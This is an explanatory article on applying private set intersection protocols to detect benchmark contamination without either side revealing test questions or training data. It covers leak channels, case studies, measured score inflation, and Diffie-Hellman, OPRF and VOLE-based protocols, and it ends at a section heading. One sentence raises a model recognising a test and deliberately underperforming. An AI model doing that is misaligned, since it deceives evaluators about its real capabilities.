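# Private set intersection for checking benchmark contamination without disclosing held-out test sets

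## What is benchmark contamination, and why can neither side show its data to the other?

Private set intersection (PSI) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let two parties compare secret sets. The parties learn which elements the sets share, or only how many, and nothing else about each other's data. One possible use is in testing AI models, where a score means little if the test questions were in the model's training text. The direct way to check is to compare the questions with that text, but this requires one side to show the other something it has good reason to keep secret. PSI could in principle make the comparison while keeping both sides' data private.

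A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MATH, for example, has a test set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and a program can check the final answers. A benchmark score usually involves two organisations, a developer and an evaluator. The developer trained the model and holds the training corpus, which is all the data used to train it, from the web pages of pretraining (the first and longest stage) to the examples and exercises of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The evaluator holds the questions. If the evaluator keeps them confidential so that nobody can train a model on them, they are called a held-out set.

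### What counts as contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) define it similarly in *TRUCE*, counting whole or partial copies at any stage of training, as well as derivatives such as translations. Some multilingual benchmarks are translated from English, so a model whose training data included only the English version of a benchmark may still be able to give the answers in Hindi or Spanish.

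Contamination can also be defined more broadly, which matters for what any comparison of texts can find. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the countermeasure it defeats. Contamination is direct when the corpus contains the question itself, in any wording, and derivative when the corpus contains the documents from which someone wrote the question. It is temporal when the model's training data postdate the event the model is asked to predict, and distributional when the corpus contains so many questions of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Acquired contamination happens during the test, for instance when a model with web access looks up the answers. Keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination.

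An overlap check between questions and corpus therefore checks for direct contamination. It could also detect derivative contamination if the evaluator included the source documents. For other kinds of contamination, there may be no shared text to find.

### How confidential questions get into a corpus

Running a benchmark on a closed model can leak the test, because an evaluator who queries the model through the developer's interface sends the developer every question. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) warns that most companies behind such interfaces reserve the option to train on what users send. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, for a total of 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The terms of use allowed OpenAI to train on the data, but the survey could not establish whether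 it did.

Evaluators also write questions from public material. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private benchmark in clinical genomics built from published case reports. Even if the questions are never released, any ordinary crawl of the web will include the reports, so Angulo and colleagues call such a benchmark "contaminated upon creation".

Contractors who write questions are another possible channel, since one might sell similar material to an evaluator as a test and to a developer as training data. The evidence for this is thin. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) names the reuse of proprietary material without a record of its origin as a cause of accidental overlap, but this describes the general problem, not a documented case of a contractor selling to both sides. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark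 Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, add that even access-controlled benchmarks can enter training data through aggregated datasets or through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. A developer's model could therefore be contaminated by questions the developer never received directly. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, also mentions intrusion and the slow leak that comes from measuring against the same hidden set many times.

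Finally, the developer may have paid for the test. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's model o3 soon scored a little over 25% on it, where earlier models had scored less than 2%, and OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only afterwards, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has their statements and solutions, except for a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was then still finishing. OpenAI would receive the statements of those 50 but not the solutions. This corrects an earlier comment by Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, who had described the reserved set as "unseen-by-OpenAI" under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

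In the same comment, Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Neither Besiroglu nor Epoch AI alleged a breach, but outsiders could only take OpenAI's word that it had kept the agreement. The case is also unusual for a private comparison because OpenAI already has most of the questions, so the only significant secret left is its corpus.

### Two disclosures from 2026

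On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard measure of programming ability. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision, contamination and bad tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

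Suspicion began at home. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description never asked for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then set up an automated interrogation. For every task, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the original human repair, and had 15 turns in which to coax task details out of three other models. All three produced some:

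- OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one task description, reproduced the exact repair.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another task, recalled the four-line change and quoted a code comment word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, returned details of the description and the repair verbatim, line numbers included.

An interrogator that has the answer can reveal it in its questions. OpenAI had a second judge model check for this, and staff read the examples that OpenAI published. The recall looks real, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. Recall of a repair also does not prove that the benchmark file was in the training corpus, because the repairs are in public code repositories and a developer who trains on those repositories also collects the answers. Even for GPT-5.2, whose corpus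 OpenAI holds, the published evidence comes from the model's outputs and not from a search of the data. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, but has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

The other disclosure appeared in July 2026, in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor's announcement of a model it had trained jointly with the AI company SpaceXAI. Cursor makes a programming tool and runs CursorBench, an internal suite that Epoch AI describes as ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor stated that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally gone into the training data, that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, and that "the exact impact is unclear". It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models.

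Cursor was both developer and evaluator, so neither role had to keep data secret from the other. The leak still happened, and afterwards the company could not quantify it. A codebase had leaked, and Cursor did not state whether it contained any task or solution word for word. A comparison using only the wording of the tasks might have found no match.

### How much contamination raises a score

Researchers measure the effect of contamination by deliberately training models on test data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on filtered web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set. They used 0, 1, 3, 10, 32 and so on up to 3,162 copies. Each model trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the copies replaced ordinary text, so contaminated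 and clean models of the same size trained on the same total amount of data.

Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around 100 copies they jumped to the ceiling. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies. The test set comes to about 1.4 million tokens, which makes it possible to work out how large a part of the training data the copies formed:

| Copies of the test set | Share of training data, 34M model | Share of training data, 344M model | Effect |
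|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% | Scores near baseline |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% | Scores near baseline |
| 100 | 21% | 2% | Scores jump to the ceiling |
| 316 | 65% | 6% | Test text almost perfectly predictable (see below) |

Scores are a blunt instrument for this, because a model must produce a whole correct solution to earn a point. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the test text, which is lower the better the model predicts each next token. They fitted the curve

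$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where $C$ is the computing power spent on training, $R$ the number of copies, and $E(R)$ the loss that would remain however much computing power one added. With no copies, $E$ came to 3.594. With 316 copies it fell to 0.0347. A single copy was enough to bring almost every model below the floor of 3.594, a level that clean training could not reach at any expense if the curve holds. So contamination can leave a mark on a model well before it shows in the score.

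The gain came entirely from recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models fell back to the level of clean ones, which is close to zero at this size. Reworded questions in a training corpus can still inflate scores, however. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) trained models on reworded test questions and tested them on the originals, and a 13-billion-parameter model reached the level of GPT-4.

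It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to the largest models. One copy of MATH makes up about 0.00014% of a trillion-token corpus, far below any share in the table, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that more training on fresh text dilutes the effect. But larger models also memorise more readily. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, with test questions inserted between 1 and 256 times. Even comparison with an otherwise identical clean model detected questions inserted once little better than chance, but questions inserted 64 times or more were almost perfectly detectable. For models in use, Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an experiment with a new, unpublished test set closely matched to the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, on which accuracy dropped by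 up to 13%.

Wei and colleagues also point out that a leaked question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have answered it incorrectly. Dropping the leaked questions recovers the uncontaminated score if they are a random sample of the test, but if they are mostly hard questions, the remaining test is easier and the score is still too high. An evaluator who learns only that 30% of the questions leaked cannot tell which case applies.

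### Why neither side hands over its data

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* points out that the standard methods for finding overlap, whether they match runs of words or look for similar meaning, need access to the training data. They also need the test questions, so someone has to hold both.

An evaluator cannot undo disclosure. Once a developer has the questions, it can train on them, by design or by accident, and the evaluator can no longer be certain that it hasn't, whatever the developer promises. Good questions are also expensive, because experts must write and check them. The forum post *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* raises a subtler concern that, even without the solutions, a model that has absorbed a benchmark's contents may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, perhaps underperforming on purpose. The evaluator may also have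 no right to share the questions. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to pass the commissioned FrontierMath problems to other parties, so it could not simply send them to Google or Anthropic for a search of their corpora.

Some researchers think evaluators withhold too much. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing questions wherever law and ethics allow, partly because developers can filter out only what they can identify. Release would help honest developers, who currently have no way to remove held-out questions from their data, but it would not protect against careless or dishonest ones. Public tools for finding overlap also require evaluators to disclose held-out questions. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* requires the submitter to upload the questions or point to a dataset that is already public.

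Developers have competitive reasons to keep their training data private. Oren, Meister and colleagues, in slides for a conference talk on proving contamination, call pretraining datasets the "secret sauce". The choice and mixture of data help set one model apart from another, and an evaluator may well work with the developer's rivals. Legal exposure is probably a stronger reason. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the mere presence of a sample in a corpus could violate copyright or privacy, and that some samples are harmful in themselves. Outsiders with access to the corpus could search it for grounds to sue. The developer may also owe other people confidentiality for personal or commercial data in the corpus. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens recording how Cursor's users work with their code, and those users would hardly expect a third party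 to read them.

There are ways around the deadlock, but each requires trust. A developer can run the comparison itself and publish the overlap, as some do for public benchmarks, but it would need the questions and has an interest in reporting a low figure. Both sides could send their data to a third party, if they could agree on one and it could protect both datasets from attackers. The evaluator could also ignore the corpus and focus on keeping the questions secret during the test. Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE for this purpose, using secure hardware or cryptography to run a private benchmark on a private model. This prevents leaks through the test itself, but it cannot show whether the questions were already in the corpus.

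### What a private comparison would have to deliver

Nobody appears to have published a contamination check that uses PSI. Searches of the research literature and the wider web, most recently in December 2026, found no trial or worked-out design. The nearest proposal on the benchmark side is TRUCE. On the training side, the closest work is on private deduplication, in which several organisations that train a model together find the texts they have in common without revealing the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) addresses this task, and *Deduplication-while-Training* (2026) describes existing schemes that rely on secure hardware or cryptography. A contamination check needs a similar operation, but organisations that deduplicate want a better shared model and gain little by lying about their data, whereas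 a developer under examination may gain a great deal.

An evaluator would want to know which of its questions are in the developer's training corpus, or at least how many, including reworded copies. The check must not reveal the questions to the developer, since that would itself leak the test set. The evaluator would also need some assurance that the developer had entered its real and complete corpus, including fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Otherwise, the check might find zero matches only because the developer had removed the test questions from the data it entered.

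The developer would want the evaluator to learn only about the matches, and would want a limit on what the evaluator may ask. A protocol that reports whether a given passage is in the corpus also works on a page of a novel or a patient's record, and a developer that fears copyright suits will not answer such queries blindly. It would therefore need assurance that the evaluator's secret set consists of test questions, just as the evaluator needs assurance about the corpus. Both would also have to agree on who sees the result. A list of the contaminated questions would let the developer clean its next corpus, but it would also tell the developer which passages in its data are on the test.

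## How does private set intersection work?

An evaluator and a developer who cannot show each other their texts could compare hashes instead, though Kolesnikov, Kumaresan and colleagues (2016) call this method insecure in *Efficient Batched Oblivious PRF with Applications to Private Set Intersection*. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and the function is designed to stop anyone from recovering the text from its hash. The evaluator could send the developer a list of hashed questions, and the developer could hash every passage in its corpus and look for matches. The 2016 paper reports that companies such as Facebook shared at least some of their data this way in 2012.

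### Why hashes are not enough

The hash function is public, so anyone who has a hash can test guesses against it. A developer with the evaluator's list of hashes could hash its corpus, as agreed, and then hash every other textbook, exam archive and forum thread it can find. Each match would reveal a test question. The evaluator could not limit or detect this, because the guessing happens on the developer's own computers.

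Guessing is even easier if the evaluator hashes overlapping pieces of each question, such as n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens), to catch partial copies. A developer that has matched one n-gram already knows all but the last token of the next one, and can try every token in the vocabulary to find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 100-token question from its first 13 tokens takes fewer than ten million hashes, which an ordinary computer can compute in a few seconds. A language model could speed this up by proposing the most likely continuations first.

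The developer could instead publish hashes of its training data in a Bloom filter, as *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a passage, the developer applies several hash functions to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and then sets the bits at those positions to one. To check a passage, anyone can compute its positions the same way and look at the bits. If any of them is zero, the developer never added the passage. If all are one, the developer probably did, though other passages may have set the same bits by chance.

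Marone and Van Durme built such a filter for the Pile, a public training corpus of about 890 gigabytes. They split the text into consecutive 50-character tiles and stored only those, which reduced the filter to 27 gigabytes, or 3% of the corpus, with a false positive rate of about one in a thousand. To check a question, the user slides a 50-character window along it one character at a time. Any copied string of at least 99 characters must contain a whole tile, so the check always detects it. With the filter, they found that the Pile contained a complete document from a 2020 test of English–Inuktitut translation.

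This would suit the evaluator, which could download the filter and check its questions in private. But it would expose the developer, because a publisher could also download the filter and check it for novels. Storing separate tiles makes an unknown document harder to reconstruct, since an attacker who has one tile must guess the next 50 characters all at once, but it doesn't stop someone who already has the text from checking for it. Marone and Van Durme acknowledge that hashing protects poorly when an attacker can list the possible inputs, though they still suggest that companies with proprietary models could release such filters. The team behind the programming model StarCoder published a 26-gigabyte filter, described in *StarCoder* (2023), but the model's training data was permissively licensed code from public repositories, so the team had much less to hide.

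Hashing works better when the secret is hard to guess and each guess is slow. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publicly test models for dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers. The questions are published in plain text, but the answers are published only as hashes. The developer hashes its model's answer and checks whether the two hashes match. Bricman uses a deliberately slow hash function, which can take about a minute per guess on one processor core, and mixes the question into each hash so that an attacker has to start again for every question. The answers must be obscure but unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. Yes-or-no answers would not work, because an attacker could find each one in at most two guesses.

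These defences do not carry over to a contamination check. The evaluator needs to hide the questions themselves, and anyone can guess a question adapted from public text. The developer would also have to run the slow function on its whole corpus. At one minute per passage, a trillion passages would take one core about 1.9 million years.

### Diffie-Hellman PSI

Offline guessing would stop if neither side could compute the hashes without the other's help. The oldest PSI protocol ensures this with secret exponents. Meadows (1986), in *A More Efficient Cryptographic Matchmaking Protocol*, showed how two users could check whether their credentials matched without revealing them if they didn't. The protocol needed a trusted third party, but only when users signed up. In 1999, Huberman, Franklin and Hogg published the version that later work usually starts from. Cryptographers disagree on how to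 divide the credit. Rosulek and Trieu (2021), in *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets*, attribute the protocol to the 1999 paper and trace its roots to Meadows. Rindal and Rosulek (2017), in *Malicious-Secure Private Set Intersection via Dual Execution*, attribute it to Meadows and credit the 1999 paper with describing it in full.

The protocol uses the same mathematics as Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. If one party raises a number $x$ to a secret power $a$ and the other raises the result to a secret power $b$, the order makes no difference:

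$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a = x^{ab}$$

The parties calculate modulo a large prime, which means that they divide each result by the prime and keep only the remainder. Raising a number to a power is then easy, but the security of the protocol rests on the assumption that nobody can feasibly undo it without knowing the exponent. In a contamination check, the protocol would run as follows:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a prime and on a public hash function that turns any text into a suitable number.
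2. The evaluator picks a secret exponent $a$, raises the number for each question to the power $a$ and sends the results.
3. The developer picks a secret exponent $b$, raises each number it has received to the power $b$ and returns the results in the same order.
4. The developer also raises the number for each of its own passages to the power $b$ and sends these in random order.
5. The evaluator raises the developer's numbers to the power $a$. Both lists now carry both exponents, so identical texts give identical numbers, and the evaluator looks for numbers that appear in both lists.

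A small example modulo 23 shows the arithmetic. Suppose three test questions map to 2, 3 and 13, and three corpus passages map to 3, 8 and 6. Only the text that maps to 3 is in both sets. The evaluator's secret exponent is 3 (unrelated to the item 3), and the developer's is 5.

| Owner | Item | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Evaluator | 3 | 4 | **12** |
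| Evaluator | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Developer | 3 | 13 | **12** |
| Developer | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Developer | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The evaluator sends 8, 4, 12 and gets back 16, 12, 18. The developer sends 13, 16, 2, which the evaluator turns into 12, 2, 8. Only 12 is in both final lists. It came second in the developer's reply, so it matches the evaluator's second question, the item 3. Both orders of calculation turn this shared item into 12. When the evaluator goes first, 3³ is 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23, and the developer then computes 4⁵, which is 1,024 and leaves 12. When the developer goes first, 3⁵ is 243, which leaves 13, and the evaluator then computes 13³, which is 2,197 and also leaves 12.

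Only numbers in the last column should be compared to find matches. The number 16, for instance, appears both in the evaluator's final list and among the numbers the developer sent, but the developer's 16 has been raised to only one exponent. Coincidences like this are common with so few numbers. The example is also easy to break, because only 11 exponents give different results and either party could try them all. Real protocols use groups so large that each number takes about 256 bits to write down.

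The developer has seen the numbers 8, 4 and 12. It can no longer check whether one of the questions is a certain textbook exercise by hashing the exercise, because it would also have to raise the hash to the evaluator's secret exponent. The evaluator can test a passage against the corpus only by including it in the list it sends. The developer cannot see what is on the list, but it can count the evaluator's guesses and refuse a list that is longer than agreed, which it could not do with a published filter.

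Each party learns how many items the other has, as OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* notes, because each item produces one number. The protocol finds only exact matches. Changing a comma in a question changes its number completely, so the parties must agree beforehand how to split and standardise their texts, or use a fuzzy version of PSI that tolerates small differences.

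A small change to step 3 hides which questions matched. If the developer shuffles its reply, for example by sorting it, the evaluator gets 12, 16, 18 instead of 16, 12, 18. The evaluator still finds 12 in both lists and knows there is one match. But it no longer knows whether 12 came from the first, second or third question, and at realistic sizes it cannot work this out. Protocols that reveal only the number of matches are called PSI-cardinality.

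### A hash that needs the other party's key

Papers on most newer protocols describe the same idea in terms of an oblivious pseudorandom function, or OPRF. A pseudorandom function is a keyed hash whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. Jarecki and Liu (2009), in *Efficient Oblivious Pseudorandom Function*, define an OPRF as a protocol between a sender who holds a key $k$ and a receiver who holds an input $x$. The receiver learns only the function value $F_k(x)$, and the sender learns nothing.

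PSI is simple to build from an OPRF. The developer holds the key, and the evaluator uses the OPRF to obtain the keyed hash of each of its questions. The developer then computes the keyed hashes of all its passages and sends them to the evaluator in random order, and the evaluator checks whether any match its own. This closely resembles the shortcut of publishing a hashed corpus, except that the evaluator cannot hash any text it did not enter into the OPRF.

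Diffie-Hellman PSI fits this description if the evaluator removes its own exponent from the developer's reply. In the example, raising any of the numbers to the 12th power leaves it unchanged. The evaluator has already raised its items to the power 3, so raising the reply to the power 4 cancels that exponent. The values 16, 12, 18 become 9, 13, 4, which are the fifth powers of 2, 3 and 13. These are keyed hashes under the developer's key, 5, and the evaluator can compare them directly with the developer's list of 13, 16, 2. The match is now 13, which again belongs to the item 3.

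### Faster protocols

Diffie-Hellman PSI needs at least one slow exponentiation for every item on either side, and a training corpus has many items. Newer protocols use oblivious transfer to replace most of these exponentiations with much faster operations. In oblivious transfer, a sender has two messages and a receiver chooses one. The receiver learns that message but nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose.

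Kolesnikov and colleagues point out that oblivious transfer (OT) of random messages is a very small OPRF. The two messages are the key, and the receiver's choice of 0 or 1 is the input. A single transfer needs slow operations, but a method called OT extension turns a few hundred transfers into millions with little extra computation. They adapted this method so that the input could be a text of any length instead of a single bit.

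In their protocol, the evaluator ends up with a random string $t$ for each of its items $x$. The developer ends up with another string $q$ for the same item, and with one secret string $s$ that serves for all items. The strings satisfy

$$q = t \oplus (\mathrm{code}(x) \wedge s)$$

where $\mathrm{code}$ is a public function that turns a text into a long, random-looking string of bits, $\oplus$ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying, and $\wedge$ keeps a one only where both strings have a one. The developer can take any passage $y$ and compute the hash of $q \oplus (\mathrm{code}(y) \wedge s)$. If $y$ is the evaluator's item, the code terms cancel and what remains is the hash of $t$, which the evaluator can also compute. If $y$ is any other text, the two codes differ in so many places that the evaluator would have to guess at least 128 bits of $s$, at the usual security level, to get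 the same result.

Each string $q$ works for only one of the evaluator's items, so the developer needs to know which string to use for a given passage. The evaluator therefore uses cuckoo hashing to place its items in bins, one per bin, with only a few possible bins for each item. The developer computes a keyed hash for every bin that a passage could be in. This is safe if both sides follow the protocol. But Pinkas, Rosulek and colleagues (2020) explain in *PSI from PaXoS* that a cheating party could find out which bin an item had gone into. An item's bin depends on which bins were already full, so this would reveal something about the other items.

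Pinkas and colleagues avoid the problem with PaXoS, a data structure in which an item's value is essentially the sum of the entries in both of its possible places, so no bin has to be chosen. Looking up a text that nobody stored also returns a value, so the structure does not reveal what it contains. PaXoS also works with OT extension, because adding two structures entry by entry adds the values stored in them. The resulting PSI protocol protects against cheating parties and is almost as fast as the best protocols that assume honest parties.

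Rindal and Schoppmann (2021), in *VOLE-PSI*, keep the data structure but replace the oblivious transfers with vector oblivious linear evaluation, or vector-OLE. This is a protocol that deals the two parties random numbers with a hidden relation between them. The evaluator gets two long lists of numbers, $A$ and $C$. The developer gets a list $B$ and a single number $\Delta$, such that in every position

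$$C = \Delta A + B$$

A public rule assigns each text $x$ a set of positions, and $C(x)$ stands for the sum of the entries of $C$ at those positions. In a simplified version of the protocol, the evaluator finds a list $P$ for which $P(x) = 0$ for each of its own questions, while for other texts $P(x)$ is almost certainly not zero. It sends the developer $A + P$, in which the random numbers in $A$ hide $P$. The developer then computes

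$$K = B + \Delta(A + P) = C + \Delta P$$

For the evaluator's questions, the last term disappears and $K(x) = C(x)$, so both parties can compute the same value. For any other text, $K(x)$ also contains $\Delta P(x)$, which the evaluator cannot compute because it doesn't know $\Delta$. The parties hash these values to get the keyed hashes for the comparison.

*Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) identified a mistake in the security proof by showing that a cheating receiver can choose $P$ so that it works for more texts than the proof allowed. The paper also presents practical attacks and fixes. In a contamination check, the evaluator would be the receiver and could use the flaw to test the corpus for more passages than the developer had agreed to. A developer relying on that limit would need a corrected version of the protocol.

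Han and colleagues also note that the faster protocols, unlike ordinary OPRFs, produce a new random key for each batch of inputs, and the receiver cannot add an item later. A developer would have to recompute the keyed hashes of its corpus for every evaluator. With Diffie-Hellman, it could keep its exponent and reuse the list. Diffie-Hellman protocols also tend to send less data, which is why Google chose one for a system that measures how often advertisements lead to purchases.

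### What the parties can choose to learn

Ordinary PSI reveals the shared elements themselves. NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)* gives the example of a user who wants to know whether any of their passwords are in a company's database of leaked ones. The user learns which passwords match, and the company learns nothing about the user's passwords. A contamination check could work the same way, with the evaluator as the user. The evaluator could then recalculate the score without the leaked questions. The developer might object that the check also tells the evaluator exactly which passages are in the training data.

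PSI-cardinality is easier for a developer to accept because the evaluator learns only the number of matches and cannot identify any particular passage. But that number does not show how much the leaks raised the score. *Private Intersection-Sum Protocols with Applications to Attributing Aggregate Ad Conversions* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that the evaluator could adapt for this purpose. In that system, one party attaches a value to each of its items, and the protocol reveals how many items match and the sum of their values, but not which items matched.

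An evaluator could attach a 1 to each question the model answered correctly and a 0 to the others. Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 70%, and the protocol reports 100 matches with a sum of 95. The model therefore answered 255 of the other 400 questions correctly, or 64%. Those 400 questions might still be easier or harder than the full set, which is the problem Wei and colleagues raised. If the evaluator attached difficulty ratings instead, the sum divided by the count would give the average difficulty of the leaked questions. Both calculations assume that each question is a single item, which is not true if the parties compare n-grams.

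Some agreements might need only a yes or no answer, such as whether more than 1% of the questions have leaked. The simple Diffie-Hellman protocol cannot give this answer without also revealing the count, but circuit PSI can. Rindal and Schoppmann describe how it splits the result between the parties. For each of the evaluator's items, each party receives one bit, and the two bits differ exactly when the item matches. In the earlier example, the evaluator might hold 1, 0, 1 and the developer 1, 1, 1, which differ only in the second place. Each party's bits look random on their own, so neither party yet knows even the number of matches.

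The parties then feed their bits into a general protocol for secure computation, which computes a function they have agreed on and reveals only the result. *Circuit-PSI with Linear Complexity via Relaxed Batch OPPRF* lists the count, a sum of attached values and a threshold test as examples. A threshold test would give the developer the most privacy but would be the least informative for the evaluator, who could accept or reject a score but not correct it.

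The parties must also agree on who receives the result. A developer that wants to clean its data would like to see the matches, and could do so if the two sides swapped roles. But it could then again test guesses about the test set by adding them to its own set. Limiting the size of the developer's set gives the evaluator little protection, since a real training corpus may have trillions of passages and a few million guesses would not stand out. Even a count of the matches could confirm a guess if the developer ran the protocol once with the guess in its set and once without. An evaluator would have good reason to insist that only it receives the result.

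If only the evaluator receives the result, the developer has to trust the evaluator to report it accurately. An evaluator who works with a rival could report 30% contamination when the protocol had found none, and the developer could not check the figure. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality* (Miao, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which both parties receive the count and the sum, even if one of them tries to cheat, unless the run stops early.

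## How are test questions and training documents turned into sets that can be compared?

PSI finds only identical elements, so the result of a contamination check depends on what the two sides use as elements. They have to split their texts into pieces small enough that a copy shares some of them with the original. Whole documents would not work, because a web page that quotes a test question also contains a title, a menu and other text, so it is never identical to the question. Developers already split texts this way when they check their own corpora against public benchmarks, and a PSI check could borrow most of their rules.

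### Normalisation and n-grams

Before cutting a text into pieces, a program normalises it, which means removing differences that do not matter. It might convert capitals to lower case and delete punctuation and extra spaces. Without this step, a copy with curly quotation marks would not match an original with straight ones. Normalisation can also remove meaningful differences. For example, if the program deletes all symbols, x + 5 and x − 5 both become x 5.

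The program then slides a window of n tokens along the text, one token at a time, and records the n-gram at each position. With n = 13, a question of 100 tokens has 88 n-grams. A training document that contains the whole question shares all 88, and one that contains only a 20-token run from it shares 8.

Short n-grams often match by chance, while long ones can stop matching after a small edit. Changing one token in the middle of a 100-token question alters 13 of its 88 13-grams, and seven well-placed changes alter all of them. An answer such as "42" is too short to contain a 13-gram, so the evaluator would have to join it to the question.

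### The rules developers have used

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, collected the rules behind several well-known models. Four of them show how much the rules differ, and not all of them suit PSI:

| Model | Unit of comparison | Condition for a match | Could PSI apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 13-grams | The question and the corpus share at least one | Yes |
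| GPT-4 (2023) | Three random 50-character strings from each question | At least one of them appears in the corpus | Yes, if the developer enters every 50-character string |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8-grams | Matching 8-grams cover more than a certain share of the question's tokens | Yes, if the evaluator learns which 8-grams match |
| Qwen2 (2024) | Whole token sequences | The longest common subsequence has at least 13 tokens and at least 60% of the length of the shorter text | No |

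For GPT-4, OpenAI deleted all spaces and symbols from the test questions and training documents before comparing them. It checked at most 150 characters of each question, so this method can miss a partial copy.

For Llama 3, Meta set a separate threshold for each benchmark, choosing the value that produced the largest significant gap between the model's score on the whole benchmark and its score on the clean questions. Whether a question counts as contaminated therefore depends on the model's results as well as on the text. An evaluator could still fit such a threshold after a PSI run, because it would know both the matches and the model's answers.

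Alibaba's rule for Qwen2 uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This tolerates inserted words, but it produces a score for each pair of texts that cannot be computed from a list of identical pieces. Alibaba used the rule to decide which training texts to remove. It then retested the model without the questions that shared a 13-gram with the training data, and PSI could find those shared 13-grams.

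The kinds of rules used have changed little since GPT-3. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, surveyed the procedures that developers disclose. DeepSeek used 10-grams for R1, and Anthropic used 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5, alongside searches for exact copies and substrings. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions comparing meaning, without describing a method.

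### Three measures of overlap

After finding the matching n-grams, a program still has to calculate how contaminated each question is. Zhang and colleagues define three measures and illustrate them with the twelve-word sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics". With n = 3, the sentence has ten n-grams. Suppose that "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how" also occur in the training data.

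| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Binary overlap | 1 if any n-gram matches, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap | Matching n-grams divided by all n-grams in the question | 3/10 |
| Token overlap | Tokens inside a matching n-gram divided by all tokens | 7/12 |

The token count is seven because "this is a" and "is a fake" contain four different words between them, and "for showing how" adds three more. Binary overlap is the most common measure and the most prone to false positives, since a single stock phrase is enough to mark a question. Zhang and colleagues call a text "dirty" if its token overlap is at least 0.8, and consider overlap likely only when both the question and its reference answer are dirty.

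The choice of measure determines which form of PSI the parties need. Ordinary PSI gives the evaluator the matching n-grams, so it can calculate all three measures. PSI-cardinality gives only the total number of matching n-grams for the whole test set. A total of 88 could mean that the corpus contains one question in full, or that 88 questions each share one stock phrase with it. Circuit PSI could avoid this ambiguity by calculating each question's token overlap inside the secure computation and revealing only how many questions reach 0.8.

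### The Stanford protocol

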